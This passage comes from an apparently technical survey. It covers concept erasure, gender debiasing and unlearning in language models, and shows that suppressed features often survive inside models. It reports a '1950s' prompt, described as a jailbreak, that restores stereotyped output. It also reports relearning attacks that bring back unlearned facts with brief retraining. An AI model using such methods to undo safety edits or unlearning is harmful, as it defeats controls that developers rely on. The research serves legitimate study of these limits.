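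With a dataset one-fiftieth the size of the original, re-purposing a gender classifier improved race recognition by 4.72 percentage points. Re-purposing a network that guessed people's ages from their tweets improved recognition of individual authors by 12.99 points. Re-purposing helped at every dataset size tested in six of the seven datasets. It made almost no difference in the seventh, which consisted of medical records.

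None of those networks had been censored. To test whether censoring prevents re-purposing, the researchers took a classifier that recognised gender in photographs of 500 people and used adversarial training to censor one layer at a time. They then tried to re-purpose the classifier to recognise the individuals. When they censored the last layer at full strength, accuracy on gender fell by less than one percentage point, but re-purposed networks still beat networks trained from scratch by 1.56 to 5.59 percentage points, depending on the layer they started from. Censoring the first layer at full strength blocked re-purposing, but it also reduced the gender classifier to guessing.

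At half strength, the trade-off was much better. Censoring the first layer lowered performance on gender by 1.66 points and removed nearly all of the advantage of re-purposing. The experiment therefore shows that censoring only the last layer, as is usual, leaves the earlier ones available, and that the right strength for an earlier layer has to be found by trial. It does not show that inner layers are impossible to censor. Earlier violence would probably be harder to censor in the first layers of a language model, because those layers also process every other use of words like "hit" and "hospital".

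### When the feature is correlated with facts that matter

The objections so far concern erasers that fail to do what their designers intended. He and colleagues prove something that would remain a problem if the eraser worked perfectly. Suppose the advice model should take account of the danger at the moment of the killing and disregard earlier violence. The two are correlated, since people who have been violent before are more likely to be dangerous now. The designers might want two kinds of linear guardedness:

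- *Global*: no linear probe can detect earlier violence across all files.
- *Task-conditional*: no linear probe can detect it among the files with present danger, or among the files without.

He and colleagues show that a representation cannot have both unless it also loses its linear information about danger. The proof rests on a standard identity that splits a covariance into parts within groups and a part between them:

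Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here x is the list of activations, z is earlier violence and q is the share of files with present danger. Among files with danger, c₁ is the covariance between the activations and earlier violence, ρ₁ is the share that mention earlier violence, and m₁ is the average activation. c₀, ρ₀ and m₀ are the same quantities for files without danger. Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and task-conditional guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. Either earlier violence is then equally common in both groups, so it was never correlated with danger, or the two groups have the same average activations, so no linear probe can detect danger.

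In an invented example of how this affects individual cases, half the files involve present danger. Earlier violence appears in 80 per cent of those files and 20 per cent of the others. Before erasure, one activation is 1 for every file with present danger and 0 for every file without it. This activation averages 0.8 across files with earlier violence and 0.2 across the rest, which violates global guardedness. Subtracting 0.6 from the activation for every file with earlier violence makes both averages 0.2.

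| File | Share of files | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and earlier violence | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Danger only | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier violence only | 10% | 0 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The designers wanted earlier violence to make no difference, but after the edit it counts against the defendant. A woman in danger from a man who had beaten her before scores 0.4, while a woman in the same danger from a man with no such history scores 1. Anyone who knows that both women were in danger can tell from their scores which man had been violent before.

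He and colleagues found this pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of treatment. About 88 per cent of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. The researchers compared LEACE with their own version, *TC-LEACE*, which makes the averages equal within each diagnosis and leaves the overall correlation alone. The scores are on the same scale as those for faces.

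| Probe | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, given the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made collapsed lungs much harder to detect linearly. Most of the loss came from comparisons between patients with a tube and patients without one. Treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones, as expected from the arithmetic. TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of the loss and hid the tube just as well among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither method hid the tube very well in the last row, because that row includes neural probes.

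A simpler test would have missed the remaining information. After LEACE, the best probe without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804 at predicting a chest tube. The diagnosis alone scores 0.886, so an auditor comparing the two scores would conclude that the representation added no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

Stronger erasers face the same conflict. He and colleagues also prove that if a representation is completely independent of earlier violence but still informative about danger, it must reveal something about earlier violence to anyone who knows whether there was danger. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the loss of accuracy. If a classifier must predict an outcome equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' actual rates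 of that outcome. For the invented files this difference is 0.8 − 0.2, so the two error rates add up to at least 60 per cent.

Parikh and colleagues also report that most well-known methods failed to remove demographic information accurately. Using one that worked, they compared full independence with independence inside each outcome class. In a dataset called Dutch, full independence lowered a probe's score for the protected group from 0.77 to 0.52, but within outcome classes the score was 0.79, slightly higher than before. The classifier's score fell from 0.90 to 0.71 with full independence, but only to 0.89 with independence inside each class.

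These results favour the conditional version whenever the feature is correlated with something that should count. But the conditional version requires the designers to decide first what should count and to label every file accordingly. *Lavallee* shows how this second relevance judgment can go wrong. Lawyers labelling files in 1985 would probably have marked "danger" only where an attack was imminent. TC-LEACE would then have removed any linear trace of earlier violence among the files marked "no danger". Those are the cases where the Supreme Court later said a history of battering could make the fear reasonable.

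### Erasers built for nonlinear probes

Defenders of erasure have responded with erasers that aim for complete independence. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which adds up how strongly many smooth functions of the activations covary with functions of the feature. In the layer with values of ±1 and ±3, the activation itself has no covariance with earlier violence, but its square does, so the HSIC is above zero. For a suitable family of functions, the HSIC is zero only when the activations and the feature are fully independent, in which case every probe fails.

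Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network that transforms the activations. The training lowers the HSIC between the network's output and the feature, and keeps the HSIC between the output and the original activations high. If labels for the main task are available, it keeps the HSIC with those high too.
2. Rewrite the output in terms of functions that still track the original activations and the task but have zero covariance with the feature. This makes the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

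Akbari and colleagues kept erasing the feature until the best of several nonlinear probes scored close to chance. The best earlier methods had left probe scores 8 to 14 percentage points higher. So the sceptics' claim that a stronger probe will usually recover an erased feature is out of date for saved representations like these, at least for the probes researchers have tried.

The amount of task performance lost to erasure varied a lot. The loss was usually smaller when Obliviator could use the task labels. It was also smaller on representations from newer language models than on BERT's, which suggests that part of the loss comes from how a model happens to mix its features rather than from any connection between them in the world. The loss grew when race was unevenly distributed across the task's classes, as expected from the proofs about correlated features.

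*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses HSIC only for removal and preserves the other information in a different way. An encoder turns the activations x into an erased version e(x), and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from e(x) and the feature z:

loss = mean of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), z)

In the one-activation layer example, the encoder could keep only the activation's sign. The decoder is also given whether there was earlier violence, so it would multiply the sign by 3 or by 1 to recover the original activation. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, because the recovery is exact and the sign is independent of earlier violence.

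The paper proves that any encoder that reaches perfect reconstruction and perfect independence has removed all information about the feature and kept as much of everything else as possible. The proof assumes that the feature is independent of all the other information in the activations, and nothing guarantees that training will produce such an encoder. In practice, the evidence that training has come close is again that newly trained probes fail to recover the feature. A related method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) guarantees perfect erasure when the representation can take only finitely many values and their distribution is known, but this distribution may be hard to estimate from little data.

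The paper compared its method with Obliviator on the biographies used to test LEACE. The table gives the approximate percentage accuracy of a profession classifier after each method had reduced a gender probe's accuracy to the level in the second column.

| Model | Gender probe | Obliviator | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
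| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

The lower figure for Obliviator usually comes from the version without profession labels, which the new method doesn't use either. For BERT, 56 per cent is about what guessing would score on gender. As a rough comparison, the linear classifier in the LEACE experiments predicted profession with 79.3 per cent accuracy from BERT's unedited activations, so removing gender almost completely may lower profession accuracy by about five points.

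Earlier violence would be harder to erase cleanly than gender because it is correlated with much else in a file. The paper includes a test on artificial data where the feature becomes steadily more dependent on one of three other quantities. A neural probe for the feature stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the related one became gradually harder to recover, though most of it was still recoverable at moderate dependence. This suggests that a good nonlinear eraser would preserve facts such as the date and place of the killing in the advice model, but would weaken facts such as the defendant's injuries and the seriousness of the threat in proportion to how closely they correlate with the beatings.

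## What remains inside language models after training against gender bias

The competing views differ on how much of a feature survives output-level training and whether the model still uses what survives. Most of the evidence concerns gender, which is easy to label and which researchers have often tried to train out of language models. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent test, in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. They fine-tuned three open chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) to express less gender bias, then compared outputs and activations before and after. They used the same prompts to measure both, whereas earlier researchers had usually used different texts for each and found little connection between the two.

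### Measuring outputs and activations on the same prompts

The prompts were short openings such as "My friend is a nurse", which give a profession but no gender. Bouchouchi and colleagues combined 14 professions with six neutral subjects, and each model continued every prompt ten times, which made 60 continuations per profession. A larger language model labelled each one female, male or neutral, going only by explicit signs such as "she" or "father". The bias score for a profession is:

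bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

If 45 of the 60 continuations about nurses are female, 3 are male and 12 are neutral, the score is 42/60, or 0.7. The *output polarization score* measures how far apart the professions are:

polarization = mean of |bias − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Here μ is the average bias over all the professions. If half of them score 0.7 and half score −0.7, μ is 0 and the polarization is 0.7. A model that calls everyone "he" has the same bias for every profession, so its polarization is 0. Polarization therefore measures stereotypes about particular professions but not a general male default.

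The researchers first found a *gender direction* in the activations at each layer by averaging the differences between the activations for pairs such as "woman" and "man", and adjusting for how much those differences varied from pair to pair. They then measured how far the activations for each prompt lay along this direction. Internal polarization is the spread of these values across professions, divided by the average size of the activations. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with 200 random directions at each layer and recorded the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

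The researchers also ran the tests on sports and on four topics that should have little to do with gender: months, languages, diseases and colours. Internal polarization for those four was about the same as for random directions. But doing better than random directions is only weak evidence that a direction tracks gender. Professions differ in many ways, and a direction that tracked indoor and outdoor work might also do better than random. The control topics do not rule this out, because months and diseases do not differ in that way. The order of the professions is better evidence that the direction tracks gender. In the original Llama model, the professions that lay furthest towards "woman" inside the model were also the ones it most often described as female.

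The training was ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on more than 12,000 examples from five datasets about gender bias. One of these, WinoBias, consists of paired sentences, but the loss scored each example separately, so it did not penalize differences within a pair. The training is therefore closer to what a developer of a chat assistant might do than to an output-level penalty. Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, going from 0.501 to 0.506.

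### What changed in Llama

Before fine-tuning, Llama's continuations almost always made nurses and secretaries female and electricians and butchers male. Fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17 and brought polarization for professions much closer to that of the control topics. The effect was weaker in Mistral.

Internal polarization in Llama also shrank, but it stayed above the random range. The order of the professions along the gender direction barely changed, and the new order matched the biases the model had expressed before fine-tuning about as well as the original order did. Weight decay is unlikely to explain the shrinkage, because the learning rate was low and the fine-tuning used LoRA. The fine-tuning examples themselves must have weakened the encoding somewhat, as the second view predicts, but they changed the outputs much more.

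Bouchouchi and colleagues then told the fine-tuned model to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, with the gender roles of the time. Output polarization rose to 0.39, close to its original level of 0.44. They call this prompt a jailbreak, but it is an open request for stereotypes, and an unbiased model could follow it using historical information. The result shows that fine-tuning left the model's information about the stereotypes intact and able to affect its output, but not that the model would express them without such a request.

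None of the prompts states a gender, so these experiments concern an association that the model supplies itself. The closest equivalent in a case file is the unexplained broken nose in a hospital record, which the advice model has to link to violence on its own. In Llama, an association of this kind remained after training but was weaker.

### Why ablation shows use and a probe does not

A successful probe shows that gender *can* be read from the activations, but the network's own later layers might ignore the numbers that the probe relies on. Directional ablation tests this by replacing the activations h with:

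h − (h·v)v

Here v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and h·v measures how far h extends along it. For example, if a layer has two activations, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2. The ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) from h, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). This result is at right angles to v, so it has no component along the gender direction. If no later calculation depended on the removed component, the output would stay the same.

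Bouchouchi and colleagues ablated the gender direction at every layer while Llama wrote its continuations. The table gives output polarization for professions.

| Model and prompt | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, neutral prompt | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| After fine-tuning, 1950s prompt | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Ablating this direction in the original model reduced polarization about as much as fine-tuning did. In the fine-tuned model, ablation removed most of the polarization that the 1950s prompt had brought back. The model was therefore using something along this direction both before and after training, which a probe could not have shown.

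It is less certain that the model was using its *association* between professions and gender. The researchers built the direction from words such as "she" and "he", so removing it everywhere may only have stopped the model from writing gendered words. The continuations would then be neutral and the polarization low, even if the model still linked nursing with women in some other way. One way to check is to test whether the ablated model can still continue "My sister is a nurse" with "she". The study also compared ablated runs only with unablated ones, not with runs that removed some other direction, so part of the drop in polarization could come from general damage to the model. Setting the component along v to zero can cause such damage if the activations for ordinary sentences lie far from zero in that direction. Karvonen and Marks avoided this in their hiring experiments by moving activations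 to the midpoint between the groups.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji supply one of the missing controls in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026). They asked models that read both images and text to guess the gender of workers in pictures where it was not visible. In Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, they removed a gender direction from the image activations at a single middle layer. The share of nurses that the model called female fell from 65 to 30 per cent, and the share of preschool teachers from 60 to 40. The share of firefighters stayed at zero. There were only 20 pictures per occupation, so the change for nurses amounts to seven pictures.

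They also tested the reverse by adding a female direction to the middle-layer activations for three occupations that the model usually called male. The share of female answers rose from about 22 to 100 per cent, while adding a random direction of the same size changed it by a few points at most. This control covers only adding a direction, not removing one, but together the two experiments are strong evidence that this model uses gender in its middle layers. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion with a smaller and older kind of language model, where changing the gender information in the word embeddings also changed the bias in the model's later behaviour.

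If ablating one direction did not change the advice model's output, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might still be using earlier violence along another direction or at another layer. The nurses are a small example of this, since 30 per cent remained female after the ablation.

### Bedtime stories and other untrained tasks

Bouchouchi and colleagues also asked Llama for two longer kinds of text about the same professions. Fine-tuning cut output polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. Internal polarization remained high in both cases. Ablating the gender direction reduced the bias in stories from the original model, so the model used that direction when writing stories too.

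The form of the text may explain the difference. A one-line continuation can avoid gender by using "they", but a bedtime story usually gives its main character a name and then a pronoun. After fine-tuning, Llama began one story with a kind and compassionate nurse called Emma. The training examples may have taught the model to write neutrally in formats like their own without teaching it to separate nursing from women.

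Alignment training can also leave a model more biased on some kinds of prompts than on others. Sun and colleagues found that the aligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely agreed with explicit racial stereotypes but often paired words in ways that implicitly expressed them.

The legal-aid office could run into this when a lawyer asks its model for something other than a probability. Suppose the designers had trained the model to give the same probability with and without the beatings. The same model might still base its whole argument on the beatings when asked to draft an opening statement. A test on probabilities alone would miss this, so the designers would have to test every kind of document that lawyers request.

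### Why earlier studies disagree

Three earlier studies used a measure called *compression*, which is higher when a probe is accurate and learns from few examples. Suppose someone has to send 10,000 gender labels to a colleague who already has the activations. If the two labels are equally common, each takes one bit, so the plain message takes 10,000 bits. To shorten it, the sender trains a probe on a small first batch, uses its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, retrains on both, and continues. If the whole message then takes 2,500 bits, the compression is 4. A score of 1 means the probe did not shorten the message. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, but changes within one study are informative.

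Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training a model against a bias made the bias easier to read from the model. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which models tend to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. After ordinary fine-tuning, compression for this word overlap was 3.2 (higher means easier to read), and the model was right on 38.9 per cent of test pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. All eight debiased models did better on those pairs, but their compression also rose, to between 3.6 and 4.9. The model with the best score, 75.3 per cent, had a compression of 4.8. On a second dataset, two of the debiasing methods lowered compression slightly.

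These methods don't use counterfactual pairs. They train a weak model to rely on the shortcut, then make the main model concentrate on the examples that the weak model gets wrong. One version multiplies the loss on each example by:

(1 − p)^γ

Here p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. An invented case with two possible answers suggests why the shortcut might become more readable. Suppose that "yes" is correct for 90 per cent of the pairs with overlapping words, and that the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. With γ = 1, the "yes" pairs have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.1 and the "no" pairs 0.1 × 0.9, so overlap no longer favours either answer. With γ = 2, the totals are 0.009 and 0.081. Overlap now favours "no" by nine to one, and the main model has to detect overlap to get those pairs right.

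This explanation fits Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that compression rose as they increased γ from 1 to 4, though they do not give it themselves. It also agrees with Rajput's proof that, in a linear model, an encoder has to stay sensitive to a feature while the training labels depend on that feature. Counterfactual augmentation is meant to remove that dependence, so compression should not rise in the same way with well-made counterfactual pairs.

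Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared several ways of changing the training data, including counterfactual augmentation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on two tasks: predicting a person's profession from a biography, and deciding which person in a text a pronoun refers to. They then froze everything except the output layer and retrained that layer on the original data to see how much bias came back.

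| Task and training data | Compression | Output bias | Output bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions, original data | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Professions, examples repeated to balance genders | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Professions, examples dropped to balance genders | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Professions, names and gender words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Pronouns, original data | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
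| Pronouns, names removed | 2.07 | 7.26 | 7.42 |
| Pronouns, counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |

For professions, output bias is the correlation between the share of women in a profession and how much better the model recognises women than men in it. For pronouns, it is the difference in performance between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that go against it.

Dropping examples produced a clear case of suppression. Output bias fell by more than half, compression did not change significantly, and most of the bias returned with a new output layer. Orgad and colleagues also froze the pretrained RoBERTa from the start and trained only an output layer, so the encoder could not change. Balanced data still reduced output bias from 0.84 to 0.16. Output bias can therefore be low even when the encoder retains everything it had before.

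Counterfactual augmentation, by contrast, reduced output bias by about two-thirds and also lowered compression, and less bias returned when the researchers retrained the output layer. The probe in this task predicted the stereotypical gender of a profession from its name, with the pronoun hidden, and the researchers tested it on professions that were not in its training data. It measured an association rather than a stated gender, as in the 2026 study of Llama.

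A third study suggests that the timing of augmentation matters. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used biographies to measure how easily a probe could read gender at each layer of several models. They reported this as compression, which is higher when gender is easier to read. In the final layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08. It was 11.98 in a version trained with counterfactual augmentation from the start of pretraining, and 20.34 in a version that received augmentation only in additional training afterwards. They describe the augmentation as replacing gendered words with neutral ones, not with words of the opposite gender. The difference between the two versions fits the argument that a network needs long training to lose a feature, although gender is still very easy to read even at the lower score.

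The choice of task often changed the encoding of gender more than any attempt to reduce bias did. Orgad and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on professions lowered compression from 10.12 to 4.12, while fine-tuning on pronouns raised it from 0.96 to 1.98. Gender helps a model decide whom "she" refers to but is much less useful for telling an architect from a surgeon. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found a large drop after training on professions, in many cases to below the level of a network with random weights. A researcher who compares a debiased model with the pretrained one, and not with a model fine-tuned on the same task without debiasing, could easily mistake the effect of fine-tuning for the effect of debiasing.

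The measured gender association also varies with the layer and the type of input. Marin-Llobet and colleagues scored the activations for each part of a picture by whether they lay closer to the embeddings of female or male words. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean collapsed towards the last layer and sometimes became male. A researcher who looked only at the last layer might conclude that the models had no such association. When Qwen2-VL read only the name of an occupation such as florist, without a picture, the female lean grew towards the last layer. The scores depend on how image activations are mapped into the space of word embeddings, and the researchers have not tested how much a different method would change them.

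These models had been through general instruction tuning, not training against gender bias in particular. Three of the four almost always wrote "the person" when asked to describe a picture, but when asked to guess the person's gender, all four called babysitters male in 72 to 97 per cent of pictures. The late collapse also appeared, more mildly, in Qwen2-VL before instruction tuning, so the tuning seems to have strengthened the collapse rather than created it.

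No study has varied the task, layer, probe and training method one at a time, so any explanation of the disagreement is partly guesswork. But the results do split by training method. Both studies that used counterfactual augmentation found that it weakened the encoding of gender, while the clear increases came from methods that reweight or repeat examples. BCT also uses pairs of prompts, and it moved the activations of Gemma 3 4B further apart, but distance does not measure how readable a feature is. None of the gender studies tested an output-level penalty.

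If the legal-aid office augmented its data during a short fine-tuning run, it should therefore expect the model to encode earlier violence somewhat more weakly, though a probe could still read it easily. If careless editing left traces of the beatings in the training data and the verdicts still depended on them, the model might come to encode them more clearly than before.

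## How much retraining brings a suppressed feature back

If the designers wanted the advice to depend on earlier violence again, they would have to retrain the model. *Recovery cost* is the number of corrected examples and training steps this takes. It means little unless compared with the recovery cost of a similar model that never learned to recognise earlier violence. Suppose the treated model needs 60 corrected files after *Lavallee*. If the other model also needs 60, whatever the treated model kept has not reduced the retraining needed. If the other model needs 3,000, the treated model has kept most of what it needs to use the feature.

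A model that relearns a suppressed feature quickly may have kept it, or the feature may be so easy to learn that any model would pick it up quickly. Song and Shmatikov could distinguish these explanations because they compared re-used layers with networks trained from scratch on the same data.

This control is hard to obtain for language models. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out that training a model from scratch on text that provably leaves the concept out is prohibitively expensive. They instead use questions about fictitious authors, whom no model can have read about. The same approach can't be used for violence, so a more practical control for the advice model is the pretrained model before any legal training, which recognises violence but has never used it to predict a verdict. If the treated model needs as many corrected files as the pretrained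 one, the designers might as well start again from the pretrained model.

### Retraining only the output layer

If the inner layers still encode the feature, the repair that needs the least retraining is to freeze them and train a new output layer. The frozen layers convert each file into a fixed list of numbers, so fitting the new layer is ordinary logistic regression.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the output layer of networks that relied on a misleading feature. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training pictures. The researchers replaced the output layer with one fitted on about 500 other pictures, in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy on the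 worst-performing combination rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1 per cent of the pictures show blond men, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. It rose less for BERT on toxic comments, from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent, where the misleading feature was the mention of an identity.

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the original networks had learned the neglected feature well but given it too little weight. They also trained several other networks, which can serve as controls, on the same balanced pictures. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

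| Earlier training | Layers trained on balanced pictures | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General photographs, then the task | Output layer | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| General photographs only | Output layer | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| General photographs only | All | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| None | All | 35.6 | 77.8 |

On Waterbirds, most of the first network's ability came from pretraining on general photographs rather than from the biased pictures. It beats the untrained network by 57 points, but it beats the best network pretrained only on general photographs by less than 4.

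A second experiment used no pretraining. Each picture had a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, and both predicted the label. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new output layer to classify the bottom halves, which the network had not been trained on. It scored 92.5 per cent when the bottom halves were other digits, 92.1 per cent for clothing and 61.4 per cent for cars and trucks. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, networks trained on whole pictures clearly beat the control only on the other digits. When the top digit was right 95 or 99 per cent of the time, they beat it on all three. The networks trained with a perfectly predictive digit scored about 92 per cent on clothing, but this does not show that they had learned about clothing, because the control scored about the same.

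These networks made little use of the feature, but nobody had trained them to ignore it. The closest test of networks that were trained to ignore a feature comes from Orgad and colleagues, who retrained the output layers of debiased RoBERTa models on biased data. Compression predicted how much bias returned. But for professions, the bias never exceeded that of the frozen pretrained model with an output layer trained on the same kind of data, so all of it could have come from pretraining.

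### When a new output layer is not enough

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, used similar stacked pictures to measure how much a network's answer depends on each half. They swapped each half in turn for the same half of another picture and recorded how far the output moved. After ordinary training, the half that should count produced 69.9 per cent of the combined effect. A new output layer raised this to 81.6 per cent, still short of the 95.6 per cent in a network trained on pictures whose digits predicted nothing.

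The cause was a step just before the output layer, where the network averages each unit's responses over the whole picture. A unit might respond to the digit in one place and to the other image elsewhere, and after averaging, the output layer cannot use one response without the other. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a trained weighting of positions, the figure rose to 95.2 per cent, because the two features were still separate before that step. The last layers of the advice model might similarly blend old injuries with those from the night of the killing, and its designers would then have to retrain earlier layers too.

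*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data could improve accuracy in the worst group but left the models susceptible to misleading features.

The new data matters more than the retraining itself. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that a new output layer was no better than the old one when the new examples had the same mix of groups as the training set, but a more balanced mix brought large gains. If the legal-aid office fitted a new output layer to verdicts from before 1990, it would get much the same advice as before. The office would need files labelled under the new rule, including some where the beatings changed the outcome.

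### Relearning a memorised secret

Researchers have compared suppression with removal most closely in work on *unlearning*, where the goal is to make a trained language model lose particular facts or passages. A common test is to retrain the model briefly and see whether the material comes back.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a small language model, with about 810,000 weights, to complete a secret sentence. They edited different parts of the model until it stopped completing the sentence, then retrained it on the secret until it gave the right completion a probability above 0.90. This took one step after an edit to the attention mechanism, two after an edit to the embeddings, and three after an edit to the feedforward layers, whether alone or combined with the attention edit. A probe still detected the secret with perfect accuracy. They conclude that if a secret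 returns in one step, it was never removed.

The experiment lacks a control needed to support that conclusion. A small model might memorise one short string in a few steps even if it had never seen it. The unedited model took two steps, although it already knew the secret and should have needed none, so differences of a step or two probably mean little. Rupa and Andy did include a control in another test, where they trained on ordinary text that never contained the secret. Over 50 steps, the edited model's probability for the secret stayed below 0.0026, and a randomly initialised model's stayed below 0.016. On this test, the edited model behaved like one that had never learned the secret.

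### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already objected that there is no reliable baseline for how long a model should take to relearn something. They proposed retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from the first set. If the model answers the second set correctly, it can't have learned those answers from the retraining.

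They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. For facts learned in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because a model can guess. If the original scored 60 per cent on questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25 per cent, which counts as 42 per cent recovery. If only accuracy above guessing is counted, 88 per cent recovery in this example becomes about 80 per cent, so retraining would still have restored most of the lost accuracy.

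Two further experiments make the method more convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger retrained a model on randomly generated birthdays it had never been taught. It scored at most 31.2 per cent on the birthdays left out, so retraining on some birthdays revealed little about the others. In the second, they taught a model birthdays while the later half of its layers was frozen, then froze the earlier half and applied unlearning to the rest. The layers that had learned the birthdays could not change during unlearning, so the information was still there, which makes this case close to suppression as defined here. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent.

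But when they taught the model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied unlearning to all its layers, less than 35 per cent of the accuracy came back with two of the three methods. This matters because the advice model learned to recognise violence in pretraining, but any link it learned between violence and verdicts came from legal fine-tuning. Invariance training might destroy that link and leave the recognition intact. The office would then have to teach the link again from labelled files.

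In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how unlearning hides facts. To estimate whether each unit supports or opposes the forgotten answer, they multiplied the unit's activation by how much a small change in that activation affects the answer's probability. After unlearning, the supporting units had lost relatively little influence, while opposition from other units had grown much more.

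Yang and colleagues then retrained Llama 3.2 3B on a tenth of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the others rose from zero to between 18 and 68 per cent, depending on which of six unlearning methods they had used. A seventh method, which penalises growth in the opposing influence, kept it to 15 per cent. After the six methods, training on 1,000 unrelated instructions also raised accuracy to between 14 and 33 per cent. This is weaker evidence because they had stopped unlearning when accuracy on the whole set reached 33 per cent, about the level of guessing, so some of the recovered answers may be different guesses.

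### Why some directions recover faster

The two-weight example shows how recovery time depends on what is left in the encoder. Invariance training ended with the encoder weight v at 0.87 and the output weight w at 0. Suppose the designers keep v fixed and retrain w until the feature again changes the logit by some target amount. Half the files mention earlier violence, and the loss is half the squared error. Each step of size s then closes a fraction sv²/2 of the remaining gap, so after T steps:

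share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−sv²T/2)

With s = 0.01, recovering 90 per cent takes about 610 steps. If v were a tenth as large, it would take 100 times as many. If v were zero, retraining the output layer would never work. But if w had stayed at 0.87, retraining the *encoder* would restore the feature as quickly as in the first case. Failure to recover the feature with a new output layer therefore doesn't prove that recovery takes many steps.

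Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive the same kind of formula for the many directions in a language model's activations:

share recovered along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. The number of steps is inversely proportional to the variance, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs 100 times as many steps. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear during retraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the high-variance directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along them.

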